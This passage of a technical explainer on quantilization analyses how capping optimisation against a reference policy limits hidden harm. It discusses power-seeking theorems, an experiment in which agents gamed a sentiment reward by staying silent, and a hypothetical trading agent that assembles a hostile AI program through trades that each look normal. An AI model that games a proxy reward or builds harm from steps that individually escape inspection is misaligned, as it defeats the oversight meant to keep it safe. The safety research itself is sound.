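The paper's running example is the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can die at once or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. The two survival outcomes count as two copies of death, so *n* is 2. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. The table counts these assignments for a quantilizer whose reference distribution gives each outcome a probability of one third.

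| *q* | Survival more likely | Death more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

At *q* = 1 the agent doesn't optimise at all, but it still survives two times in three because it survives in two of the three outcomes. The uniform distribution already has this tendency, and lowering *q* doesn't reverse it. For a real system, the larger set would contain the outcomes it can reach only by staying switched on or controlling more resources, which is why the paper describes the tendency as seeking power.

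The result depends on the distribution being uniform over outcomes. Choosing actions uniformly at random doesn't generally make all outcomes equally likely, just as a driver who turns the wheel at random isn't equally likely to arrive at every address. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a robot given random motor commands would tend to gain power.

A lopsided reference distribution can remove the tendency altogether. If it gives death a probability of 0.98 and each fruit 0.01, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 survives at most four per cent of the time under all six assignments. Similarly, if people rarely seize control of resources, a quantilizer that uses human behaviour as its reference will rarely do so either, as long as its cap is moderate.

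The theorem also counts utility functions without estimating how likely designers are to choose each one. The paper states that its results don't prove that people will build misaligned, power-seeking systems. Thorstad goes further in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, arguing that several such theorems, including this one, don't establish the kind of instrumental convergence that the case for existential risk requires. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. Choosing a reference distribution requires only the narrower lesson that a uniform distribution over outcomes gives no protection against power-seeking.

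### Learned imitators

A thousand recordings of human behaviour are unlikely to include a plan with a probability of one in a million. To reach such rare plans, or to act in situations that no recording covers, the designer has to train a model that predicts what people would do. The quantilizer's average hidden cost can then be up to 1/*q* times the model's, which may itself be much higher than the human's. If people never take a certain disastrous action but the model gives it a probability of 0.001, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 may take it as often as one time in ten.

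Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that even an ideal learner has this problem. They study a method related to quantilization that limits the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent and the imitator. To calculate this divergence, take the logarithm of the factor by which the agent has raised the probability of its behaviour relative to the imitator, and average it over what the agent does. A quantilizer's divergence is at most the logarithm of 1/*q*, but another agent with the same divergence can raise the probability of some options by more than a factor of 1/*q*, because the KL limit applies only to the average.

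Their imitator is Bayesian. It considers every computable model of the demonstrator, weights each by its simplicity and by how well it has predicted the record so far, and averages their predictions. The argument then runs as follows:

- Take an event that has never occurred in the record but is simple to describe.
- For every model of the human, there is a second model that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, and then predicts behaviour that scores almost as highly as possible on the proxy utility.
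- The second model's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ, which covers the descriptions of the event, the utility function and a target score, plus a small constant. Its initial weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times that of the first.
- The record can't separate the two models, because they differ only after an event that hasn't happened. The ratio between their weights stays the same however much data the imitator sees.

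Once the event occurs, the imitator assigns a probability of at least 2^−Δ to near-optimal pursuit of the proxy, even if the real human would never behave that way. An agent with a large enough KL allowance can wait for the event and then switch to that behaviour.

The last step also applies to a quantilizer that chooses among complete plans, although Cohen and colleagues don't analyse quantilizers. A strategy can pursue the proxy near-optimally with a cap of at most 2^Δ. A quantilizer gets at least as much proxy utility as any other strategy with the same cap, so one with *q* = 2^−Δ does at least as well. If Δ were 20 bits, a *q* of about one in a million would be enough. At 100 bits, *q* would have to be around 10⁻³⁰, which no sensible designer would choose. The theorem therefore matters mainly for agents with very large caps, although 2^−Δ is only the minimum probability of the bad behaviour,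 and a real imitator might give it more.

More training data helps very little. As the record grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They give the example of self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

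They also tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student played by Mixtral. The agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as scored by another model. Mixtral without this further training was the imitator, and the KL limit for a whole conversation was 10 or 20 nats, the unit of divergence under natural logarithms.

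With an allowance of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty reply counted as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5 out of 1. The agents used much of their allowance at the start to make silence likely, and staying silent after that used almost no more of it. With 10 nats the agents did the same, but less consistently. GPT-3.5-turbo, which judged pairs of transcripts, preferred untrained Mixtral to the 20-nat agents 88.7 per cent of the time and to the 10-nat agents 84.7 per cent.

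Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed close to the imitator while moving far from the people the imitator copies. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can reach simple, unhuman behaviour with only a small KL divergence from a learned imitator. It doesn't test whether the best-scoring behaviour is generally simple, as they acknowledge, and Mixtral is not an explicitly Bayesian learner. It also doesn't show that a quantilizer with a cap of 22,000 would fall silent, since the KL limit is looser than a cap.

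As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model gives it. Suppose two plausible models give three actions probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The pessimistic imitator gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks a human for help. If the true model of the human is among the plausible ones, which Cohen and colleagues can guarantee with high probability, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the human does. So if an agent makes no action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the imitator does, the same cap holds relative to the human.

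Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of plausible ones, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. The agent also needs a human available to respond to its requests. In theory these become rarer over time, but the agent will still make them in unfamiliar situations, where the designer may have most wanted it to act on its own.

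## Quantilizing whole episodes

A designer can treat an entire boat race as one decision. Before the start, the agent quantilizes over complete ways of running the race, then follows the one it drew until the finish. The theorems for a single decision then apply, provided the agent can actually choose each of the options.

### Plans, policies and trajectories

A fixed plan is a list of actions that the agent carries out whatever it observes, such as steering a boat left for two seconds and then straight ahead for five. Under a policy, the agent's actions depend on what it observes, so it can correct the course when a wave pushes the boat aside. A trajectory is the full record of one episode, including the observations.

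In a deterministic world with a known starting point, plans, policies and trajectories amount to the same thing. A policy always receives the same observations, so it always produces the same list of actions, which determines the trajectory. In a random world, one plan or policy can lead to many trajectories. The agent can choose a plan or policy but not a trajectory, because the trajectory depends partly on chance.

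### The guarantee for plans and policies

The proof of the bound on hidden cost used only the cap and did not require an option to be a single action. The bound therefore also applies when each option is a fixed plan or a policy, with its hidden cost averaged over everything that might happen. The optimality theorem and the formula for the best *q* also carry over, with the error budget now covering a whole episode.

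The hidden cost may be any non-negative function of the whole episode, so it can come from a combination of steps that are harmless separately. A cleaning robot does no damage by pouring either bleach or ammonia into a bucket, but mixing the two produces a poisonous gas. The bound covers such combinations even if the designer doesn't know which ones are dangerous.

If quantilizing makes no policy more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under the reference distribution, then it makes no trajectory more than 1/*q* times as likely either. This is because a given policy leads to each trajectory with the same probability, whether the policy came from the quantilizer or the reference distribution.

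### Selecting good trajectories selects luck

Suppose an agent chooses once between action A, which leads to a good state half the time, and action B, which never does. The reference distribution picks A with probability 0.2. In a tenth of its trajectories, the agent picks A and reaches the good state. In another tenth it picks A and reaches a bad state, and in the rest it picks B. No policy reaches the good state more than half the time, but the top tenth of trajectories all reach it, so a designer who judged the agent by those trajectories would expect it to succeed every time.

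The agent takes the right action in this example, but selecting lucky trajectories can also lead it to a worse one. Suppose the good state is worth 1 and the bad state 0, and a third action, C, always yields 0.9. The reference probabilities of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The top tenth of trajectories are still those in which A happened to reach the good state, so an agent that copies their actions takes A and scores 0.5 on average. A quantilizer that ranks policies by expected utility ranks C first and, with *q* = 0.1, always takes it.

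The opposite error can also occur. If the good state is worth 3, A is the better action, with an average of 1.5. But the top 30 per cent of trajectories include all those with C and only the half of those with A that reach the good state, so an agent that copies them takes C two times out of three, whereas a policy quantilizer with *q* = 0.3 takes A that often. Benjamin Kolb's project proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* describes agents that copy the top trajectories as risk-seeking in some situations and risk-avoiding in others.

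A similar effect appears in the cross-entropy method, an older search technique for control problems that repeatedly adapts a distribution over proposed solutions according to how they score. According to *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013), the method optimises a quantile of the score. An option can do well on that quantile and still have a poor average, as A does when C is available.

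The distinction also matters when interpreting experiments. Carey states his theorems for policies, but the quantilizers in his tests learned by imitating the highest-scoring recordings of human play. When chance affects the score, some of those recordings scored highly because the player was lucky.

### Running the quantilizer one action at a time

In a deterministic world, an agent can quantilize a whole episode without choosing the entire plan in advance. Let *V*(*h*) be the probability that the reference policy, continuing from history *h*, ends in the top fraction. (If only part of an episode's probability fits into the top fraction, that episode counts in the same proportion.) After each history, the agent multiplies the reference probability of every available action by the value of *V* after that action, then rescales the products to sum to one. With *ha* for the history after taking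 action *a*,

*Q*(*a* | *h*) = *D*(*a* | *h*) *V*(*ha*) / *V*(*h*).

The probability of a complete episode is the product of these terms. Each intermediate *V* appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these values cancel. The initial value is *q*, because the reference policy ends in its own top *q* with probability *q*, and the final value is 1 for an episode that lies wholly in the top fraction. The product is therefore the episode's reference probability divided by *q*, as in the definition of a quantilizer.

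Suppose an episode has two steps, and at each step the reference policy takes a bold action with probability 0.2 and a careful one with probability 0.8.

| Episode | Proxy utility | Reference | *q* = 0.2 | *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold, bold | 4 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Bold, careful | 3 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Careful, bold | 2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |
| Careful, careful | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |

With *q* = 0.2, the top fraction consists of the two episodes that begin with the bold action. The agent therefore always starts with that action, making it five times as likely as under the reference policy, which is the most the cap allows. Every continuation is then in the top fraction, so at the second step the agent follows the reference policy and takes the bold action one time in five.

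With *q* = 0.1, only 0.06 of the 0.16 probability of "bold, careful" fits within the top 0.1, so that episode gets a weight of 0.06 / 0.16 = 0.375. After a bold start, we multiply the reference probability of each second action by the weight of the episode it completes, which gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for bold and 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3 for careful. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives probabilities of 0.4 for bold and 0.6 for careful.

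Although the agent chooses one action at a time, this differs from step-wise quantilization. Step-wise quantilization with *q* = 0.2 would pick the bold action at both steps, making "bold, bold" 25 times as likely as under the reference policy. The same happens if the agent re-ranks the remaining plans after each action and quantilizes again. To keep a single cap for the whole episode, the agent has to keep using the top fraction of plans that it fixed at the start.

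A whole-episode quantilizer also has to keep track of the points it has already collected because, as Kolb points out, they determine how many more it needs to cross the threshold. An ordinary maximiser of total reward can ignore them, since they add the same amount to every possible future. Suppose the top fraction begins at 100 points and the score never goes down. A boat with 60 points still has to favour high-scoring moves, but once it reaches 100 it can go back to steering as a human would.

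In a random world, the cancellation fails because *V* after an action is an average over what the world might do next, and the next observation can move *V* well above or below that average. After bad luck, the rule makes the agent compensate with actions that the reference policy hardly ever takes.

Suppose each episode starts with a coin toss. After heads, the episode scores highly whatever the agent does. After tails, it scores highly only if the agent cheats, which the reference policy does once in 1,000 times. About half of all reference episodes score highly, so if a designer sets the top fraction to include exactly those episodes, they would expect a cap of about 2. But after tails, only cheating leads to the top fraction, so the agent always cheats. It therefore cheats in half of all episodes, while the reference policy cheats in one out of 2,000, so the true cap is 1,000.

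A quantilizer over policies stays within its cap in this example. With *q* = 0.5, it draws the policy of cheating after tails with probability 0.002, twice the reference probability. Kolb recognises that ranking policies by expected utility avoids the problem with randomness, but considers it infeasible to split that procedure into separate action probabilities. A policy's rank depends on everything it would do, including its responses to observations that never arrive, so an agent can't tell from the history alone whether an action belongs to a top-ranking policy. The straightforward method is therefore to draw the whole policy at the start and stick to it.

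### Why the gain per game shrinks

MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. To see why, suppose the agent plays *T* independent games and its proxy utility is the sum of the results. Under the reference distribution, each result has mean μ and standard deviation σ.

The total has mean *T*μ. Because the variances of independent games add, its standard deviation is σ√*T*, which grows more slowly than the total. Good and bad choices partly cancel out over a long episode, so even the best tenth of episodes are only a little better than average.

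To make this exact, let *w* be the factor by which the quantilizer changes the probability of an episode. It lies between 0 and 1/*q*, and its average under the reference distribution is 1. The average of *w*² is therefore at most 1/*q*, which means that the variance of *w* is at most 1/*q* − 1. The quantilizer's gain over imitation is the covariance between *w* and the total utility, and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. So

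total gain ≤ σ√*T* × √(1/*q* − 1).

Dividing by *T* gives a gain per game of at most σ√(1/*q* − 1)/√*T*, which shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer. The proof uses only the cap, so the limit applies to every strategy with the same cap.

The average utility per game already declines with two games. Suppose the agent names a number between 0 and 1 in each game and receives that number as utility, and the reference distribution is uniform. With *q* = 1/8 and a single game, the quantilizer names a number above 0.875 and scores 0.9375 on average. With two games, it draws from all pairs whose sum is at least 1.5, which includes pairs such as 0.6 and 0.95, and its average falls to 0.833 per game.

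Over a long series of *T* such games, the total is close to normally distributed, and with *q* = 0.1 the gain per game is about 0.51/√*T*, which is 0.10 for 25 games and 0.01 for 2,500. Lowering *q* can restore the gain, but keeping an advantage of 0.10 per game over 2,500 games would require a *q* of around 10⁻⁶⁷.

The hidden cost doesn't shrink in the same way. If the error budget is 0.005 per game, an episode of *T* games has a budget of 0.005 × *T*, and the quantilizer may multiply all of it by 1/*q*. The formula from the one-decision case then gives the following values of *q* and guarantees. For comparison, imitation guarantees 0.495 per game.

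| Number of games | Best *q* | Guaranteed true utility per game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 25 | 0.16 | 0.557 |
| 2,500 | 0.77 | 0.496 |

Over 2,500 games, the best whole-episode quantilizer is barely distinguishable from an imitator. The guarantee is so weak because it allows for harm that depends on any combination of moves across the series. Quantilizing each game separately keeps the gain per game but no longer protects against harm that depends on moves in several games.

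Not every long episode has this problem. The limit depends on how much the totals vary under the reference distribution, and they vary much more if the same demonstrators do well in every game. Suppose a tenth of the demonstrators are experts who average 0.8 per game, and the others average 0.5. Over a long series, the top tenth of episodes come almost entirely from the experts, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 scores about 0.8 per game, compared with 0.53 for imitation, however many games it plays. The gain also isn't diluted when an episode's score depends mainly on one decision.

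Conversely, dilution can affect a single decision if the agent ranks policies. Suppose the agent will see one of 10,000 equally likely pictures and has to name what is in it, and the reference policy names each picture correctly with probability 0.1. The designer needs a distribution over whole policies and can get one by drawing an answer for every picture independently. Almost every policy then names about 10 per cent of the pictures correctly, and the top tenth of policies average about 10.5 per cent.

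A policy that named every picture correctly would make no trajectory more than ten times as likely as the reference policy does. The quantilizer would almost never draw that policy, because it ranks each policy on 9,999 pictures that the agent will never see. If the distribution instead consisted of one tenth experts, who know all the answers, and nine tenths people who know none, the quantilizer would draw an expert every time, even though the reference policy would be right just as often as before on any single picture. The step-by-step probabilities therefore don't fully determine what a policy quantilizer will do, and the designer also has to decide how answers to different observations are correlated.

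### The cost of ranking whole plans

With ten actions and 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ fixed plans. There are far more policies, because a policy specifies an action for every possible series of observations. Even with only two actions, two possible observations after each action and ten steps, a policy covers 1,023 situations, so there are 2¹⁰²³, or about 10³⁰⁸, policies.

An agent can avoid listing every plan if *q* is not too small. For example, it can draw 1,000 plans from the reference distribution, estimate the utility of each, and pick at random from the best 100. This approximates a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1. With *q* = one in a million, the same procedure would need millions of draws to find a few candidates, and the agent would have to predict a complete episode for each draw. In a random world, the agent also has to average several simulated runs per policy, because a policy that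 got lucky in a single run would rank too high. This multiplies the computation again.

An agent that chooses one action at a time has to calculate *V* instead of doing the ranking. In a small deterministic world, it can work backwards from the end of the episode, but it needs a separate value for each combination of position, time and score so far. A course with 1,000 positions and 500 possible scores requires half a million values for every time step. In larger worlds the agent has to estimate *V*, which is hardest when *q* is small, because nearly all simulated continuations then miss the top fraction and provide little information about which action to prefer.

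## Quantilizing each step

A step-wise quantilizer doesn't have to rank whole plans. After each history, it ranks only the actions available at that moment, keeps the top-ranked actions that make up a fraction *q* of the reference policy's probability for that step, samples one of them, observes the result and repeats the process. With ten actions available at each of 20 steps, it makes only 20 rankings of ten actions each. Its gain per game also doesn't shrink over a long series of games, whereas a whole-episode quantilizer's usually does. However, it puts a much weaker limit on harm that develops over several steps.

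### The value that ranks the next action

A single action, such as a turn of the steering wheel, has no final score, so the designer has to decide what value to rank it by. One option is the expected proxy utility of the whole episode, but this depends on which policy chooses the later actions. The calculation can assume that it is the reference policy, the quantilizer itself or an ideal maximiser. Alternatively, the agent can rank actions by how a person would evaluate the situation a short time later.

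These values can produce very different agents. Suppose a boat chooses one of three routes and then makes one more decision, which determines its score. Open water always scores 4. In the channel, the reference policy's second decision scores 10 with probability 0.05, 6 with probability 0.15, and 0 otherwise. At the reef, it scores 12 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. The table gives each route's expected score, with *q* = 0.2 for the quantilizer.

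| Route | Reference probability | Reference policy continues | Quantilizer continues | Maximiser continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Channel | 0.2 | 1.4 | 7 | 10 |
| Reef | 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.6 | 12 |

Every route has a reference probability of at least 0.2, so the quantilizer always takes the highest-ranked one. It chooses open water if we rank the routes assuming that the reference policy will make the second decision, the channel if we assume the quantilizer will, and the reef if we assume a maximiser will. But the quantilizer makes that decision in all three cases, so its average scores are 4, 7 and 0.6, compared with 2.7 for imitation. Choosing the reef does worse than imitation because the reef's high rank depends on a final manoeuvre that the quantilizer will make only one time in 20.

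If the agent ranks actions by the proxy utility expected when the reference policy takes over afterwards, quantilizing each step never gives less expected proxy utility than imitation. An agent that quantilizes only the first step and then imitates has moved probability towards actions that do better under that continuation, so it at least matches pure imitation. Quantilizing the first two steps at least matches quantilizing only the first, for the same reason, and so on to the end of the episode. The expected utility used for ranking is also fairly easy to estimate, by simulating the reference policy from each action onwards. But this ranking undervalues routes such as the channel, which do well only if the later decisions are better than the human's.

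Ranking actions by the quantilizer's own continuation gives the highest expected proxy utility of any strategy with the same cap at every step. At the last step only one decision remains, so the optimality theorem for single decisions applies. One step earlier, the value of each action is the most that any such strategy can obtain after it, so the theorem applies again, and the argument repeats back to the start. The agent can calculate these values by working backwards from the end, as in ordinary planning, but using the average over the top *q* at each step instead of the maximum.

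### Caps multiply

Whichever value the designer chooses, the caps of the separate steps multiply. The probability of a trajectory is the product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the world's probabilities for its observations. The world responds to a given action in the same way whoever took it, so its terms cancel when we divide the quantilizer's probability by the reference policy's. For an episode of *T* steps, this leaves *T* factors of the form *Q*(*a* | *h*)/*D*(*a* | *h*), each at most 1/*q*. Therefore

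probability under the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*)ᵀ × probability under the reference policy.

A trajectory reaches this limit if every one of its actions ranks above the boundary. The table shows how large the limit becomes.

| *q* at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.11 | 2.73 | 23,200 |
| 0.9 | 2.87 | 37,600 | 6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 10³⁰¹ |

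Even if the agent discards only the worst tenth of its options at each step (*q* = 0.9), a 100-step episode can become about 37,600 times as likely as under the reference distribution. Carey's guarantee, which limits the average hidden cost to ε/*q*, therefore covers a task with many steps only if each option is a complete policy. A designer who put the per-step *q* of 0.9 into that formula could underestimate the possible cost by a factor of more than 30,000.

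To keep the cap over 100 steps down to 100, the designer has to set *q* to about 0.955 at each step, because 0.955¹⁰⁰ is about 0.01. An agent with this setting hardly optimises, and its total over 100 rounds of the number-naming game rises only from 50 to about 52.3. A whole-episode quantilizer with the same cap gets about 57.7.

The designer can also use different values of *q* at different steps. The cap for the episode is the product of the caps at its steps, so in a 100-step episode, a cap of 100 allows *q* = 0.1 at two steps if the agent imitates the reference policy at the other 98. This would suit a task with two decisions that matter far more than the rest, as long as the designer knows which ones they are.

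### Harm that takes many steps

Suppose a disaster happens if and only if the agent takes an action from the top half of the ranking at each of 20 steps. The reference policy does this with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about once in a million episodes. A step-wise quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 samples only from the top half, so it causes the disaster every time. A whole-episode quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 at most doubles the reference probability, to about two in a million.

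The step-wise agent's actions are abnormal only in combination. An inspector who looked at them one at a time would find nothing unusual, because each comes from a range that people choose half the time, and the agent is at most twice as likely as a person to take it.

The effect appears when the agent names numbers in just two games. With *q* = 1/8 in each, both numbers are always above 0.875. The reference distribution produces such a pair once in 64 tries, so harm that occurs only with these pairs becomes 64 times as likely. Quantilizing the two games together makes the same harm eight times as likely.

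Taylor gives a more elaborate example, in which a trading system buys or sells one Google share every minute. The reference distribution gives each action a probability of one half. Another computer records every purchase as a 0 and every sale as a 1, and after a million entries it runs the record as a program. If the record is the code of a hostile AI, that AI starts running. Each trade in this sequence is at most twice as likely as under the reference distribution, but the reference distribution would practically never produce the whole sequence.

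Taylor notes that quantilizing each trade independently would not lead to this outcome, because the profit on a single trade gives the agent no reason to write a program. If the agent instead ranked each trade by the proxy utility of the whole episode, and running the program scored highly, then with *q* = 0.5 it could choose the right bit every minute.

A long series of selected actions also takes the agent into unfamiliar situations. A hundred actions in a row at the 99th percentile of human behaviour are together far more extreme than the 99th percentile, because the probability that a human would choose from the top one per cent 100 times running is 10⁻²⁰⁰. There are no recordings of what people do after such a history, so a learned reference policy has to extrapolate, and the agent then quantilizes the extrapolation.

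### When the cost bound stays at 1/*q*

Under two conditions, step-wise quantilization multiplies the average hidden cost by at most 1/*q*, however long the episode lasts:

- The total hidden cost is the sum of the costs of the separate steps.
- After every possible history, the reference policy's average cost at the next step is within the budget for that step.

Write *c*(*h*, *a*) for the hidden cost of taking action *a* after history *h*, and ε*ₜ* for the budget at step *t*. The second condition means that Σ *D*(*a* | *h*) *c*(*h*, *a*) ≤ ε*ₜ* for every history *h* that leads to step *t*. The proof for a single decision then gives

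Σ *Q*(*a* | *h*) *c*(*h*, *a*) ≤ ε*ₜ*/*q*.

This is true after every history, so it doesn't matter which histories the quantilizer makes more common. Over *t* steps, the average total cost is therefore at most (ε₁ + … + ε*ₜ*)/*q*. The caps on whole trajectories still multiply, but the adversary can't exploit this because no cost depends on a whole trajectory.

Independent games meet the second condition easily, since nothing that happens in one game changes the possible moves or costs in another. In connected tasks, the condition can fail even when the total cost is a plain sum. Suppose a boat reaches a shallow channel only by making two particular turns, each of which the reference policy makes with probability 0.1. Entering the channel does damage worth 1, and nothing else does damage. The reference policy's average damage is 0.01. If both turns score highly, a step-wise quantilizer with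 *q* = 0.1 always makes them, so its average damage is 1, which is 100 times as much, not ten. The budget fails after a history that human pilots seldom produce.

A designer who relies on the second condition therefore has to vouch for the reference policy in every state the agent might reach. A good record over normal episodes isn't enough, because it is weak evidence of how well people would cope after 50 moves they would not have made themselves.

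### A hundred games under both rules

Suppose the agent plays 100 independent games. In each game, proxy utility is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference distribution, and the error budget is 0.005. As calculated earlier, the best fraction for one such game is *q* = 0.1, which guarantees 0.9. Quantilizing each game separately therefore guarantees 90 in total.

A whole-episode quantilizer has a total budget of 0.5. The reference distribution's total score is close to normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2.89. Solving the threshold equation from the one-decision case gives a *q* of about 0.28. The expected proxy utility is then about 53.5 and the average hidden cost is at most 1.8, which leaves a guarantee of about 51.7, compared with 49.5 for imitation.

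However, the guarantee of 90 assumes that harm in each game depends only on the move in that game. The guarantee of 51.7 allows harm to depend on any combination of moves, as long as it averages at most 0.5 per episode under the reference distribution.

Swapping the assumptions shows how much each rule depends on its own. If harm arises separately in each game, the whole-episode quantilizer with *q* = 0.28 guarantees about 52.9. It makes no single move more than about 1.22 times as likely as the reference distribution does, so the hidden cost is at most about 0.6, but its proxy utility is only 53.5. If harm can depend on any combination of moves, step-wise quantilization with *q* = 0.1 guarantees nothing useful, because its cap over the whole episode is 10¹⁰⁰. The best *q* for each step is then 1, which means imitating the reference distribution and guarantees 49.5.

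Taylor left open whether some assumption between these extremes would permit separate quantilization while excluding cases like the trading program. One candidate is that each harm depends on the moves in at most *k* games. If the games are independent, quantilizing each one separately makes any combination of moves in *k* games at most 1/*q*ᵏ times as likely as under the reference distribution. With a total budget of 0.5, the guarantee is 100(1 − *q*/2) − 0.5/*q*ᵏ, and the designer can choose the *q* that maximises it.

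| Games that one harm can depend on | Best *q* for each game | Guaranteed total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 90 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 79.6 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 72.3 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 55.4 |
| 100 | 1 | 49.5 |

Accounting for harm that takes two moves, such as the cleaning robot mixing bleach and ammonia, loses about ten points but keeps most of the gain over imitation. However, the designer has to know *k*, and in the trading example *k* could be anything up to a million.

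### Ranking by a person's evaluation

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical guarantees for AI alignment, proposes a form of step-wise quantilization that ranks policies by a person's evaluation. The user reports how likely they think eventual success is, and how likely they think failure is in the near future. The AI divides time into short intervals. In each one, it quantilizes over short-term policies, with the user's own policy as the reference, and ranks them by the probability of success the user would report at the end of the interval.

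The main hazard is that the user's report could be corrupted, for instance if something manipulates the user into reporting a high probability. If the user's own policy leads to corruption with probability ε during an interval, the AI's policy does so with probability at most ε/*q*. Kosoy bounds ε using the user's reported probability of failure in the near future, which she assumes is low. The AI can then look for a *q* that is guaranteed to improve the user's prospects on average.

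For example, suppose the user's courses of action over the next interval have reported success probabilities spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and the probability of corruption is at most 0.001. A corrupted report can overstate the true probability by at most 1, so the error budget is 0.001. The threshold equation then gives *q* = 0.1 and a guaranteed success probability of 0.58, compared with at most 0.5 for the user acting alone. This assumes that the user's uncorrupted reports are accurate.

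The AI in Kosoy's scheme maximises expected utility under a constraint that protects the user from ending up worse off than they would be without the AI. Kosoy uses quantilization to show that at least one strategy can satisfy this constraint and still help the user, though the AI may find better ones. When a commenter objected that an agent drawing on the user's policy can take only actions the user might take, she agreed that this is limiting but said that safety requires it.

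Kosoy illustrates the method with chess. In each interval, the AI looks for a short series of moves leading to a position that the user would judge good but would need luck to reach alone. Repeating this makes its play over the whole game much stronger than the user's. It would still lose to a program that optimised only for winning, and Kosoy accepts that her AI might not be able to compete with an unconstrained one.

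Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, objected that repeated quantilization has much worse bounds than quantilizing the whole game once. He imagined a powerful AI that strongly prefers to turn off the stars until the universe is colder, which humans would forbid. The AI can approach this outcome through many ordinary-looking actions, each of which ranks highly because of where it eventually leads, rather than through a single action that the reference policy makes rare. Likewise, in chess, the human may have misjudged many of the moves that both the human and the computer rate highly.

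Kosoy replied that in each interval her AI quantilizes only for the user's evaluation at the end of that interval, so it doesn't set a long-term goal and approach it in small, human-looking steps. Steiner had taken "short-term quantilization" to mean ranking short-term policies by their expected utility in the long run, and he agreed that his story doesn't work if the AI only tries to raise the user's reported estimates. He added that the method then relies heavily on those estimates.

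His original objection still holds for an agent that ranks actions by their long-run proxy utility, as the example of the 20-step disaster shows. Kosoy's ranking removes the distant goal that coordinates the steps, so the AI would reliably approach that disaster only if the user rated each intermediate position among the better half. The caps still multiply, though, so the AI can end up far from anything the user would have done.

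That could still happen if the user makes the same mistake throughout. A chess player who overrates attacking positions would steer the AI towards them in every interval, and the error would show only when the attack failed. Kosoy suggests that extra information can improve a person's judgement. For example, someone who knows that a move came from an exhaustive search can rate it as good without understanding why. Such assurance is seldom available outside games.

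The risk of corruption also adds up over intervals. In the numerical example, it could be as high as one per cent per interval, even if the user's policy stays within its limit of 0.1 per cent after every history. Over 100 intervals, the chance of at least one corrupted report could reach 63 per cent, compared with at most 10 per cent for the user acting alone. To keep the AI's total risk below one per cent with the same *q*, the user's risk would have to be no more than about one in 100,000 per interval.

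## Quantilizing how often states are visited

Step-wise quantilization keeps its 1/*q* bound on hidden cost only if the reference policy stays within budget after every history, even those that people seldom produce. In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy worked out a third form of quantilization, which needs the budget to hold only on average. It caps how much more often the agent visits each state of the world than the reference policy does. In the earlier example, the step-wise quantilizer entered the shallow channel 100 times as often as human pilots did. With a cap of 10, the agent would enter it at most 10 times as often as they did, whatever series of turns led there.

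### States and their frequencies

Kosoy works with a finite Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It has finitely many states and actions, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Each state *s* has a reward *R*(*s*), which serves as the proxy utility. The process runs forever, so later steps have to count for less. Geometric discounting with a factor λ between 0 and 1 gives step *n*, counting from 0, the weight (1 − λ)λⁿ, and these weights sum to one.

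The discounted frequency of a state under a policy is

*Z*(*s*) = (1 − λ) Σ λⁿ × (probability of being in *s* at step *n*),

with the sum running over all steps. It equals the probability of finding the agent in *s* if the process stops at a random moment, with a chance of 1 − λ after each step. The expected discounted reward is Σ *Z*(*s*)*R*(*s*), so two policies with the same frequencies earn the same.

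Suppose a boat starts in a harbour, and λ is 0.5. At each step in the harbour, it can wait, take a long route or take a shortcut. On the long route, the boat reaches a fishing ground half the time and otherwise turns back to the harbour. On the shortcut, it reaches the fishing ground four times in five and runs onto a sandbank one time in five. Once at the fishing ground or on the sandbank, it stays there. The human pilots who supply the reference policy wait with probability 0.625, take the long route with probability 0.25 and the shortcut with probability 0.125.

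| State | Proxy reward per step | Frequency under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 1 | 0.8 |
| Fishing ground | 10 | 0.18 |
| Sandbank | 0 | 0.02 |

At each step, the pilots in the harbour stay there with probability 0.75, so the harbour's frequency is 0.5 × (1 + 0.375 + 0.375² + …) = 0.8. They reach the fishing ground nine times as often as the sandbank, so the remaining 0.2 splits into 0.18 for the fishing ground and 0.02 for the sandbank.

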